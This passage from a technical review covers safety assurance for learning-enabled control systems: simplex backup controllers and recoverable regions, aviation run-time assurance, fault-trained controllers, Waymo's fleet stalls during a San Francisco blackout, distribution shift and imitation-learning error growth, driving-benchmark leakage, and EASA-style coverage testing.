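- The *backup* is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- The *decision module* checks the state at regular intervals and chooses which of the two has control.

The backup doesn't need to do everything the learned controller does, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to the design. A second copy of the learned controller would make a poor backup because both copies would share the same design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out. A backup that uses different algorithms or sensors is less likely to fail at the same time as the learned controller.

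An early example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, as Sha describes in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary one can keep it stable. The secondary controller's scope therefore limits the normal controller's scope, even when nothing has failed.

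The *recoverable region* R is the set of states from which the backup is guaranteed to keep the system safe. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use proofs of safety to find such a region. It isn't enough for the decision module to check that the current state x is in R, because the state will change before the next check. Let F(x) be all the states that the system could reach in one control period, whatever the learned controller commands. The learned controller may keep control only while

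F(x) ⊆ R

that is, while every one of those states is recoverable.

A car approaches a stopped truck at 30 m/s, which is slightly above the example's speed limit but keeps the numbers round. On a dry road the backup needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop, which is 90 metres at this speed, so R contains states with at least that much room. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in between, the car could travel 3.0 metres and reach 30.2 m/s before the next check. The backup would then need 91.1 metres to stop, so the decision module has to switch to the backup unless the truck is at least 94.1 metres away. If it checked only once a second, the minimum distance would be 132 metres.

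Under Sha's rule, the decision module rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other, without having to judge whether it is good. However, the guarantee requires a correct estimate of the state. If the decision module relies on the same broken camera as the learned controller, it may estimate that the truck is 150 metres away when it is 80. The decision module therefore needs its own sensors, or at least a cautious estimate of how wrong the shared ones could be. The learned controller must also be unable to corrupt or delay the backup, for instance by using up a shared processor.

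### How much caution the backup needs

A recoverable region that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the car switch to its backup when nothing is wrong. If engineers calculated R for a very wet road and used it every day, the car in the example would need 165 metres at 30 m/s, even on a dry road where 90 metres would be enough.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this caution in two ways. They do the computationally demanding analysis during design, separately for different ranges of conditions, and the robot uses the results to construct a region for its current conditions. They also allow several backups, since one may recover from states that another can't. On a small wheeled robot, their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13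 in the worst case, less than a tenth of the control period. The architecture kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when a learned controller trained to imitate examples made mistakes.

Safety filters and blending are alternatives to a hard switch, but both have drawbacks. A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible, but near the edge of the safe region it can turn on and off rapidly and wear out the actuators. Blending mixes the two controllers' commands, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches, but a blend of two safe manoeuvres can steer into an obstacle. Jäger and colleagues therefore prefer switching when computing power is limited, although with frequent switches between several backups, designers must again decide how long to wait between switches.

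Each system needs its own switching rule, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), so engineers can't copy one from another machine.

### A time budget for the switch

The rule F(x) ⊆ R assumes that the decision module knows the state at every check. When a camera fails, the car first has to detect the failure, and it keeps moving in the meantime. At 30 m/s, one second of detection delay costs 30 metres. A complete budget for the car on a dry road might look like this:

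| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Deciding to switch | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Starting the backup | 0.4 s | 12 m |
| Waiting for the brakes to bite | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 5.0 s | 75 m |
| Total | 7.0 s | 135 m |

If a truck stood 100 metres ahead when the camera failed, the car would hit it at about 74 km/h. Stopping takes 75 metres of braking, so to avoid the collision the car would have to start braking within 25 metres, or 0.83 seconds. The brakes take half a second of that to respond, which leaves a third of a second for detection, decision and takeover.

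A monitor that reacts to a single bad image would detect the fault sooner, but it would also react to a splash of water. Waiting for ten bad images in a row reduces false alarms but uses more of the budget. The developers could instead keep the same delays and lower the normal speed limit. If the car takes two seconds to start braking, the highest speed from which it can stop within 100 metres is about 89 km/h. The car would then have to drive below its old limit of 100 km/h every day, even if the fault never occurred.

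### When a fault weakens the backup

Engineers usually calculate the recoverable region for a machine in good condition. If the car loses half its braking force, its stopping distance from 30 m/s on a dry road increases from 90 metres to 165 metres. A decision module that still uses the old region will leave the learned controller in charge for too long.

In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) address this weakness of the original design. Their system estimates how far the machine's motion departs from its model's prediction. It switches to a robust backup if the discrepancy exceeds a threshold or if the state is about to leave the safe region. One of their examples is a cart balancing a pole, where damage to the wheels increases friction. They prove that the backup keeps the system close to a known ideal model despite such damage, which lets them calculate a safe region in advance.

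Their proof assumes bounds on the effect of each fault and a minimum time between faults. It also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, so it would not cover a broken camera or a jammed brake. Developers who rely on such a proof should include these assumptions in the failover scope, because they are as important there as a speed limit.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this family of designs run-time assurance. ASTM International covers it in F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017 for bounding the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions, which may be learned. A monitor checks whether the aircraft remains within set bounds, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if it doesn't. Developers concentrate their strongest evidence on the monitor, switch and recovery function, which are much simpler than the complex function.

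Aircraft already combine components with different levels of evidence. In Sha's example, an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest level of the aviation software standard DO-178B, takes commands from a more complex flight guidance system certified only to Level C. Run-time assurance extends this arrangement to components that may never reach a high level on their own. These could include learned components, which EASA for now excludes from the two most critical levels.

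A system that follows F3269 still needs an operating scope. A recovery function that levels the wings and climbs is safe in open sky but may not be safe when another aircraft is overhead. Its developers have to state the altitudes, speeds and surrounding traffic in which it works, and the monitor has to act before the aircraft leaves those conditions.

### Training a controller on simulated faults

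Developers can also train the controller to cope with faults, which would widen the degraded mode. Normal operation provides few examples of faults. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of recordings have about a 90% chance of containing no failure. Developers therefore create faults in a simulator.

*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) surveys several designs for spacecraft. In some, a separate component estimates the fault and passes the estimate to the controller. In others, the controller learns to compensate without an explicit description of the fault.

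Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, tested the second approach on a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters. Each fault changes the thrust according to

applied thrust = s × commanded thrust + δ

where s = 1 and δ = 0 for a healthy thruster. A value of s below 1 describes a weak thruster, s = 0 a dead one, and a positive δ one that is stuck open. The robot had to reach a target and stay within 5 centimetres of it.

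Over the first tenth of training, the maximum number of faulty thrusters rose from zero to four, and the simulator drew the actual number at random for each attempt. Once the maximum reached four, about four in five attempts included a fault, far more than any real robot would experience. The method trains an actor network, which chooses the actions, and a critic network, which helps the actor learn by estimating how well an attempt will go. Only the critic received the true faults, and it isn't needed after training.

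| Controller | Success with four faults from the start | Success with four faults partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without faults | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| Trained with faults and an informed critic | 70.2% | 64.7% |
| Receives the true faults at all times | 82.4% | 75.5% |

Training on faults wasn't enough by itself. Four other controllers trained on the same faults, but with an uninformed critic, each succeeded at most 4.0% of the time. The type of fault also mattered. The best controller without fault information succeeded 96.2% of the time with four weak thrusters but only 52.2% with four dead ones.

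The last column of the table supports the point about the state at takeover. Even a controller with perfect knowledge of the faults did worse when the faults began partway through, probably because the robot was already moving and had less time left. A developer who tests only faults that are present from the start will overestimate how well the controller handles faults in service.

Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied a small simulated aircraft on which the rudder or one aileron (a surface that rolls the aircraft) could stick. The controller received a description of the fault. In training, the surface stuck either from the start or at a random moment, at 0, 25% or 50% of its maximum deflection in either direction. They left out larger deflections because the aircraft might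 not have enough control left to follow its path.

The next test used a fault that was absent from training, in which the rudder's stuck position kept changing for up to 10 seconds. An ordinary network that received the fault description as extra inputs strayed up to 160 metres from its path, compared with 37 metres for the fixed faults it trained on. A network whose internal calculations changed with the fault strayed at most 27 metres, compared with 21. Both would need a further fallback for a rudder stuck at 80%, which was left out of training but could still happen.

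These results come entirely from simulation. They make learned fault tolerance a promising way to keep a damaged machine useful in degraded mode. But a 70% success rate would be far too low for a last-resort controller, whose failure would cause a crash, so that role still needs a simple backup.

### When a whole fleet falls back at once

A fallback that works for one car can fail when hundreds use it together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Their requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

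In response to questions from the state regulator, Waymo (2026) later reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They handled the first hours without notable problems. At about 5 pm requests began to rise far above their usual number, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service. The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area, including some that had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The cars drove on autonomously after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest.

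For a single car, waiting for confirmation is reasonable because a short pause at a dark junction does little harm, while a wrong decision could cause a serious crash. As a hypothetical example of the same rule in a fleet, suppose each moving car asks for confirmation every eight minutes, and 40 remote staff each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 80 requests a minute.

| Cars in the area | Cars waiting at any time | Wait for each request |
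|---|---|---|
| 400 | about 24 | about 30 seconds |
| 800 | 160 | 2 minutes |
| 1,600 | 960 | 12 minutes |

With 800 or more cars, the staff can keep only 640 moving. In practice the delays would probably be worse, because waiting cars block others. Some robotaxis blocked one another during the power cut, and Smith suggests this is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent. Smith also asks what would have happened if the power cut had disabled all wireless communication, since the cars then could not have received help.

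Waymo introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during its early deployment and found it effective in smaller power cuts. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems right, but it also means the failover scope lacked a parameter for how many other cars are waiting for help. Whether a car can wait safely depends on that number, which its cameras and radar cannot measure. Waymo now has alerts for sudden increases in requests and can mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often.

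A Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had also obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its filing, Waymo mentions two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars by hand.

On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stalled again in San Francisco, among the crowds at a fireworks show. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reports that Waymo had restricted where passengers could order rides and had a team ready to move stuck cars. Some cars ran out of battery in the gridlock, and tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic to reach them. The recovery plan depended on open roads, and the stalled cars were helping to block them.

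## Comparing the scope with what the controller has learned

A driving situation can be inside the operating scope but unlike anything in the training data, or outside the scope but similar to the training data. The right remedy depends on which mismatch occurs.

### Regions of the scope and the model

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the relationship with four regions:

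- *W*, the world, contains everything the system could encounter.
- *C*, the stated scope, is the part of W for which developers have to assure safe operation.
- *M* is the part of C that the model has learned.
- *B* consists of gaps within M, where the model makes errors because of its structure or the way developers trained it.

Their example is a component that recognises traffic signs in a car for the European market. It can fail on a sign for different reasons:

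| Where the sign falls | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outside C | a Chinese sign | exclude China from the scope, and monitor for signs that the car has left the scope |
| In C but outside M | a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images | collect more images of it |
| In B | a sign that the model failed to learn because developers chose the training settings with the best overall score | retrain with other settings or another type of model |

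These remedies are not interchangeable. If the model had plenty of images of a sign and still failed to learn it, another thousand may not help. Excluding a rare European sign from the scope doesn't help, because a car on a European street could still encounter it.

Gaps of type B are easy to overlook. Suppose a test set has 100,000 images of signs, of which 200 show one particular sign. A model that gets all 200 wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. If it does slightly better than other models on common signs, it can still have the best overall score, and developers who choose by that score will pick it. They would notice the gap only if they scored each sign separately.

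Hodge and colleagues use "out of distribution" broadly enough to include these gaps. EASA defines the term more narrowly, by comparing an input with the training data, so a sign in B may be in distribution. The controller can therefore give a wrong answer even when an input resembles the training data.

### When the model works beyond the scope

Hodge and colleagues draw M inside C, but a model may also work outside the stated scope. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a planner in simulation on city streets, junctions and roundabouts in Parma, at an average speed of 23 km/h. They then tested it on highways at up to 90 km/h and on streets in other parts of the map. A scope that named only the training districts would have excluded all of these tests.

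The planner collided in 3.75% of the 400 familiar episodes and 2.75% of the 100 unfamiliar ones. The difference is about one collision in 100 episodes, so the planner probably wasn't better on highways, but there is no sign that it was worse. It stayed on the road in 98% of the unfamiliar episodes, compared with 93.75% of the familiar ones, because highways have no tight corners to cut.

The planner received a top-down drawing of the road and vehicles instead of camera images, and a highway drawn this way looks much like a wide, straight street. The simulator also left out sensor noise and hidden objects. Even so, the planner had more trouble keeping to the centre of the lane at high speed.

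Other controllers perform badly in unfamiliar conditions. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared driving policies trained in one simulated town. In four unfamiliar towns, three policies succeeded in only 5.8%, 6.8% and 14.3% of attempts on average. A town with a large highway network was among the hardest. Developers who suspect that a model works beyond its scope should therefore test it there before they widen the scope. Until then, they can treat any extra competence as a safety margin of unknown size.

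### Covariate shift

Let x be an input, such as an image, and y the right answer for it. Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and service while the right answer for each input stays the same:

p_train(x) ≠ p_service(x), but p_train(y | x) = p_service(y | x)

A typical case is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Stop signs mean the same thing in the dark, but few of the training images were dark.

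Suppose a sign detector misses 0.1% of signs by day and 5% by night, and 95% of its test images show daytime. Its average miss rate in the test is about 0.35%. A delivery company then uses a car with this detector equally by day and by night. The average miss rate rises to 2.55%, more than seven times the tested figure, although the model hasn't changed and the scope always included both day and night.

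Hodge and colleagues list several causes of covariate shift. A fault can blur the camera's images, there can be more rain than the designers expected, or an owner can import an American car to Britain. The training data may also underrepresent some conditions because they are expensive or dangerous to record. The shift can then occur even while the car stays within its scope.

In *concept shift*, by contrast, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. If a new law lets cars turn right at a red light, the junction looks the same as before, but a car turning right no longer has to wait for green. More images with the old answers would make the problem worse, so developers have to relabel the data.

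### How a controller changes its own inputs

Unlike a model that labels photographs, a model that steers a car affects its own next input, because a small steering error changes what the camera sees a moment later. If the new view differs from the training data, the next error may be larger.

The effect is best understood for imitation learning, in which a controller learns from records of an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that plain copying can make errors compound. Suppose a copied controller picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert visits. It makes T decisions in a row, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Its total cost can then exceed the expert's by at most

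εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this limit is 10. At ten decisions a second, 100 decisions take 10 seconds.

The square appears because one mistake can spoil every later step. In the worst case, the controller errs at every step after its first mistake. A first mistake at step 1 costs 100 steps, one at step 2 costs 99, and so on. Each has a probability of about 0.001, so the expected cost is roughly

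0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) ≈ 5

The bound of 10 is about twice the cost in this simple case. If the mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the expected cost would be εT = 0.1. Over 1,000 decisions, the bound reaches 1,000, which is the highest possible cost, so it provides no guarantee.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It trains the controller on situations that its own mistakes produce:

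1. The expert drives, and the developers train a controller on the records.
2. The controller drives, sometimes sharing control with the expert, and reaches situations that the expert would have avoided.
3. The expert states the right action for each of these situations.
4. The developers add the answers to the old data, retrain the controller and return to step 2.

If a controller has an error rate of ε in the situations that it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most

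uεT

where u is the greatest extra cost of a single wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example this comes to 0.1u. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 2, the limit is 0.2 instead of 10. But if a single mistake can put the car in a ditch, u may be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again. The two values of ε also come from different situations, and the controller may find it harder to keep its error rate at 0.001 in the situations that follow its own mistakes.

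*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that the quadratic growth isn't inevitable. Plain copying of a consistent expert can achieve linear growth when error in training is measured by the logarithmic loss. This requires, among other things, that the family of models include one that matches the expert exactly.

However, steering and braking are continuous actions, which can be much harder to copy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors in operation can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that recovers from disturbances by itself. The proof covers controllers that respond smoothly to the current state and have at most simple random noise. It relies on demonstrations that fit two different systems, and copying the expert well enough for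 one destabilises the other. In their simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned controllers.

They also identify two ways to reduce the problem. The controller can carry out a short sequence of actions before it responds to a new observation, or the expert's demonstrations can cover a wider range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both. Demonstrations of recovery seem particularly valuable for robot arms. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that small motor errors led to large failures, and attributed these failures to training data that seldom showed a robot recovering.

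### Unfamiliar situations inside every limit

The car in the running example is travelling at 90 km/h on a dry freeway, with 400 metres of visibility and clean cameras. The drivers who supplied its training data stayed within 30 centimetres of the lane centre. A slight steering error then puts the car 80 centimetres off centre and turns it 2 degrees towards the edge.

The five scope parameters haven't changed, so the car is still well inside its scope. But the lane lines now cross the image at an angle that appears in few training images, and the training data has hardly any examples of how to correct it. A drive can therefore stay within every named range and still reach situations that the controller has never learned to handle.

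The developers could add the distance from the lane centre as a parameter, but the car's angle, rate of turn and position relative to nearby vehicles can become unfamiliar in the same way. If they leave any of these out, the controller could still meet unfamiliar situations that the parameters don't describe. Good results on recorded data won't reveal the problem. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a low error on held-out recordings as necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability, because the recordings contain only situations that the expert reached.

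### New streets in the same cities

Unfamiliar inputs can arise even when the controller makes no mistakes. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) tested planners on new streets in cities that were already in the planners' training data.

NAVSIM is a widely used benchmark of recorded driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In its first version, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Poh and colleagues redivided the recordings so that training and test scenes came from separate districts, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. They trained each planner separately on the old and new divisions, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. For most of these scenes, the old division included another drive past the same place.

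The score runs from 0 to 100 and takes account of collisions, leaving the road and progress.

| Planner | Score, old division | Score, new division | Scenes scoring zero, old | Scenes scoring zero, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

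The average scores fell only moderately, but complete failures roughly doubled for the two best planners. Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion and can't recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates the effect of the different mix of training data alone.

The advantage of the old division came almost entirely from places that a training drive had passed. DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points higher with the old division in those places and 0.7 points higher elsewhere. Planners trained on the old division also drew stretches of road that no camera could see.

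This is strong evidence that being inside the scope differs from being in distribution. A scope that lists city, road type, speed, weather and light would include both sets of streets, and no sensible developer would list every street the training cars had passed. The tests were also open-loop and used recorded scenes, so the figures leave out compounding errors.

Researchers disagree about how much of a planner's performance comes from memory. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera images with memories of earlier drives at the same place. This planner matched or beat leading ones on NAVSIM without any view of the current traffic, though it did much worse on two other benchmarks. Löwens and colleagues still doubt that memorised locations explain the performance of ordinary planners. Poh and colleagues report that Löwens's team removed Pittsburgh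 from the training data and found no drop for DrivoR in a test that included re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested two other planners on the original recordings, both scored about 11 points lower in Pittsburgh. Nobody has yet shown whether memory of a place also helps in re-rendered scenes.

The same problem affected nuScenes, an older benchmark. About 85% of its standard test data overlapped geographically with the training data, and models that draw maps lost about half their accuracy once researchers separated the training and test locations.

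A new city can be a bigger change for a controller than a new street in a familiar city. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained only in Boston had an average path error of 0.61 metres there and a collision rate of 0.01%. In three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, its error was 1.06 to 1.32 metres and its collision rate 0.10% to 0.51%. Adapting the model during the test recovered 10% to 36% of the lost path accuracy. Similar cities may need much less work. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that the self-driving company Wayve has moved large models to comparable cities without new training, but that cities with distinctly different traffic need new demonstrations.

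### One change at a time

When a controller fails in a new city, it is hard to tell what caused the failure, because cities differ in so many ways. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) therefore uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, except for a single change in one of them, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.

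On the changed routes, the share completed successfully fell by an average of 22.8% across seven learned models. A hand-written planner with full information about the scene, extended to handle the new situations, dropped only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the changed routes were drivable.

For the four strongest models, the size of the drop depended on what the car had to do. A combined score fell by about 7% when the car had to slow down or stop for an unfamiliar object, by 34% when it had to steer around one, and by 54% when the situation required unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In one test, a wall stood across the road, usually with a large photograph of a road on it. All four models, including one that used lidar, scored close to 100 without the wall and 0 with it.

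Better perception wouldn't solve all of this. One model, PlanT 2.0, receives the true position of every object from the simulator, yet its success rate fell from 85% to 58%. It got a perfect score for steering around roadworks with traffic cones at the side, but scored 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the large warning sign. The lidar model depended on the sign instead, and its already low score of 33 fell to 0 without it. Both models had apparently learned to respond to the usual markers of roadworks without learning to avoid objects in the lane.

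### Cameras, arms and delays

Robot arms show similar weaknesses, and researchers can change their conditions more precisely. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They changed one condition of a simulated task at a time. These are the success rates of three of the models:

| Model | Unchanged | New camera position | New starting pose | New lighting | New background |
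|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% |

Moving the camera or the arm changes the relation between the image and the movement the arm needs to make, while new lighting changes only the image. A second camera on the wrist helps because it moves with the arm. Without its wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 16.8% of the time from a new camera position.

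Newer models perform better, but the types of change that cause them the most difficulty are much the same. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models averaged 95% success under new lighting, 60% after changes to the robot and 58% after changes to the camera. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) adds faults and altered physics. Several models that succeeded about 95% of the time under normal conditions averaged between 50% and 60% across its tests. On average, success rates fell to 48% of their normal level with delayed actions and to 70% with changed object dynamics.

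A condition may seem harmless in a test because the model ignores it. In *LIBERO-Plus*, rewording the instructions had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues then removed the instructions altogether, and the model's success rate barely changed on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object, the model tended to pick up the original one. Developers would therefore have been wrong to drop wording from their list of parameters because of the first test.

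In a simulator, developers can compare scope and training more directly because they choose the physical parameters. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, call a new setting in distribution if its parameters, such as mass, fall within the set that the training data cover well. They train several models to estimate how well the robot will do, and widen the range of simulated conditions step by step until the models agree closely enough on a small set of recordings from the place where the robot will work. This lets developers check for a mismatch before the robot operates there, but the simulation can only cover properties that somebody thought to vary.

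### Do people name the right conditions?

Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a scope defined in human terms describes the wrong thing. A neural network processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions in which it works may have little to do with categories such as fog or rain. In one of their examples, a detector labelled a picture of street art on a building as a bus. Nobody could have predicted that error from limits on weather or speed. Engineers who use a scope defined in human terms to decide what to test may miss hazards and become falsely confident.

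The experiments support much of this diagnosis. The driving models relied on cones and warning signs, and the planners relied on streets they had effectively memorised. For a camera-based robot, the position of the camera mattered far more than lighting, which most people would put near the top of a list of conditions.

Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers design the system with the human scope, then investigate the trained model to find out where it actually works. The results would guide monitoring and other safety measures. Engineers would retrain the model only if a gap is dangerous and there is no better way to deal with it, because retraining can move the boundaries of what the model does well and undermine measures that relied on the old boundaries. Ryan and McDermid are unsure whether this approach is feasible, as it would require translating the model's internal numbers into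 descriptions of the world that safety engineers can use.

A scope defined in human terms can be useful even if it doesn't match the model's competence. A car can measure whether visibility is at least 100 metres and stop if it isn't. A regulator can ask why the developers chose 100 and demand 150, and an accident investigator can check whether the car kept to the limit. Nobody can yet do this with a boundary expressed in the network's own numbers. Some limits, such as the top speed, reflect the harm a crash would do as well as the network's ability.

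This reply justifies keeping the scope but doesn't show that the model works throughout it, so developers also need to do what Ryan and McDermid suggest. What the developers find may be hard to turn into a limit. Suppose they discover that the car avoids roadworks only when there are cones. Adding "no roadworks without cones" to the scope would achieve little, because the car can't detect when it has reached such roadworks. The developers could instead exclude streets where the city has registered roadworks, or collect images of roadworks without cones and retrain the model. An outsider could check the first change by reading the list of excluded streets, and the second by removing the cones from roadworks on a test track and watching what the car does.

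## Testing every mode and the combinations within it

Changing one condition at a time, for example by removing the cones from a test track, can miss failures that need several conditions at once, such as a wet road, a low sun and a dirty lens. The number of combinations grows quickly. If engineers divide each of ten parameters into five bands, the scope contains 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one test a minute, they would need nearly 19 years to run each combination once, and would then have to start again for the next mode.

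### Reducing the number of combinations

Engineers can leave out combinations that never occur. Suppose two of the ten parameters are air temperature and snow on the road, and 10 of their 25 combinations are impossible, such as deep snow at 30°C. Leaving these out cuts the total by 40%, to 5,859,375. If the engineers exclude a combination that can occur, testing won't reveal the mistake. For example, they might rule out a white road at 20°C, which a summer hailstorm can cause.

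Dropping whole parameters removes far more combinations. If only four of the ten seem to matter for safety, 625 remain. The tests may then miss a failure that depends on one of the other six. Varying those six at random from test to test, instead of holding them fixed, at least gives such a failure a chance to appear.

Pairwise testing keeps all ten parameters but requires only that, for any two parameters, every combination of their bands appears in some test. The 45 pairs of parameters have 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total. Each test includes 45 of these, so a few dozen tests are enough.

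| What the tests must include | Number to cover | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of all ten parameters | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |
| Every combination of any three | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every combination of any two | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every band of each parameter | 50 | 5 |

Pairwise testing leaves most three-way combinations untested. Any three parameters have 125 combinations, and a set of 50 tests can include at most 50 of them. The car could pass every test and still miss pedestrians whenever the road is wet, the sun is low and the lens is dirty. If a tester deletes a test because it calls for an impossible combination, such as deep snow at 30°C, the other 44 pairs in that test may also go untested.

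Pairs are still a sensible minimum. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a set of simulated driving tests is adequate. The measure scores pairs as well as single categories because driving failures often arise when a context and a behaviour interact. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets a higher minimum. Its test set must cover chosen cells (combinations of bands), both edges of every band, all two-way or three-way combinations of the influential parameters, and malfunctions.

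To test a band such as "50 to 80 km/h", testers must choose an actual speed for the car. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), they often draw values at random from each band, weighted by how likely those values are on real roads. They may then group the hazardous results and keep the centre of each group as the final test. This saves time, but the centre of a group is rarely its worst case.

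Nobody has settled how much coverage is enough. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, found only one study that addressed the completeness of testing for end-to-end systems. Practitioners considered the study's approach highly relevant but still didn't know how to set a coverage target.

### What EASA asks developers to cover

Three objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper deal with coverage:

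- DM-08 concerns the data. The test data should cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
- LM-16 concerns the trained model. Developers should evaluate its performance across all pairs of ODD parameters, and check across the whole ODD that small disturbances don't upset its output.
- IMP-12 asks for the same coverage of pairs once the model is running inside its component.

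EASA suggests dividing the scope into hypercubes, boxes with one dimension per parameter, and counting the data points in each. It doesn't say how fine the division should be or how many points are enough, but expects developers to decide case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement.

Stefani and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration in which EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace compared only two categories, the mission pattern and the operating environment. The team judged completeness by looking at a plot.

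### A coverage check, step by step

Stefani and colleagues turn the hypercube idea into a procedure with a number at the end:

1. Combine parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that the combined parameter doesn't hide a dangerous difference.
2. Find out how the remaining parameters depend on one another, and separate the links that follow from physics from those that only data can reveal.
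3. Use these links to remove combinations that cannot occur or don't matter for safety, and keep any doubtful ones.
4. Divide each parameter into bands, with narrower bands where a small change matters more.
5. Divide the number of cells that contain at least one test by the number of cells that remain. The result must be 1.

If the result is below 1, the procedure lists the empty cells, and developers add tests for them and count again. A combination that is unlikely but possible still needs a test, unless the certification authority agrees to leave out the least likely ones.

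The case study is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. It has five parameters:

| Parameter | Range | Bands | Bands kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
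| Previous advice | 9 types | 9 | 1 |

The full division has 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues reduce the last column to 192,000 by having the other aircraft fly level and by ignoring the previous advice.

They then remove encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in altitude to meet. The largest altitude difference that still matters, in feet, is

h = 100 + 53.3τ

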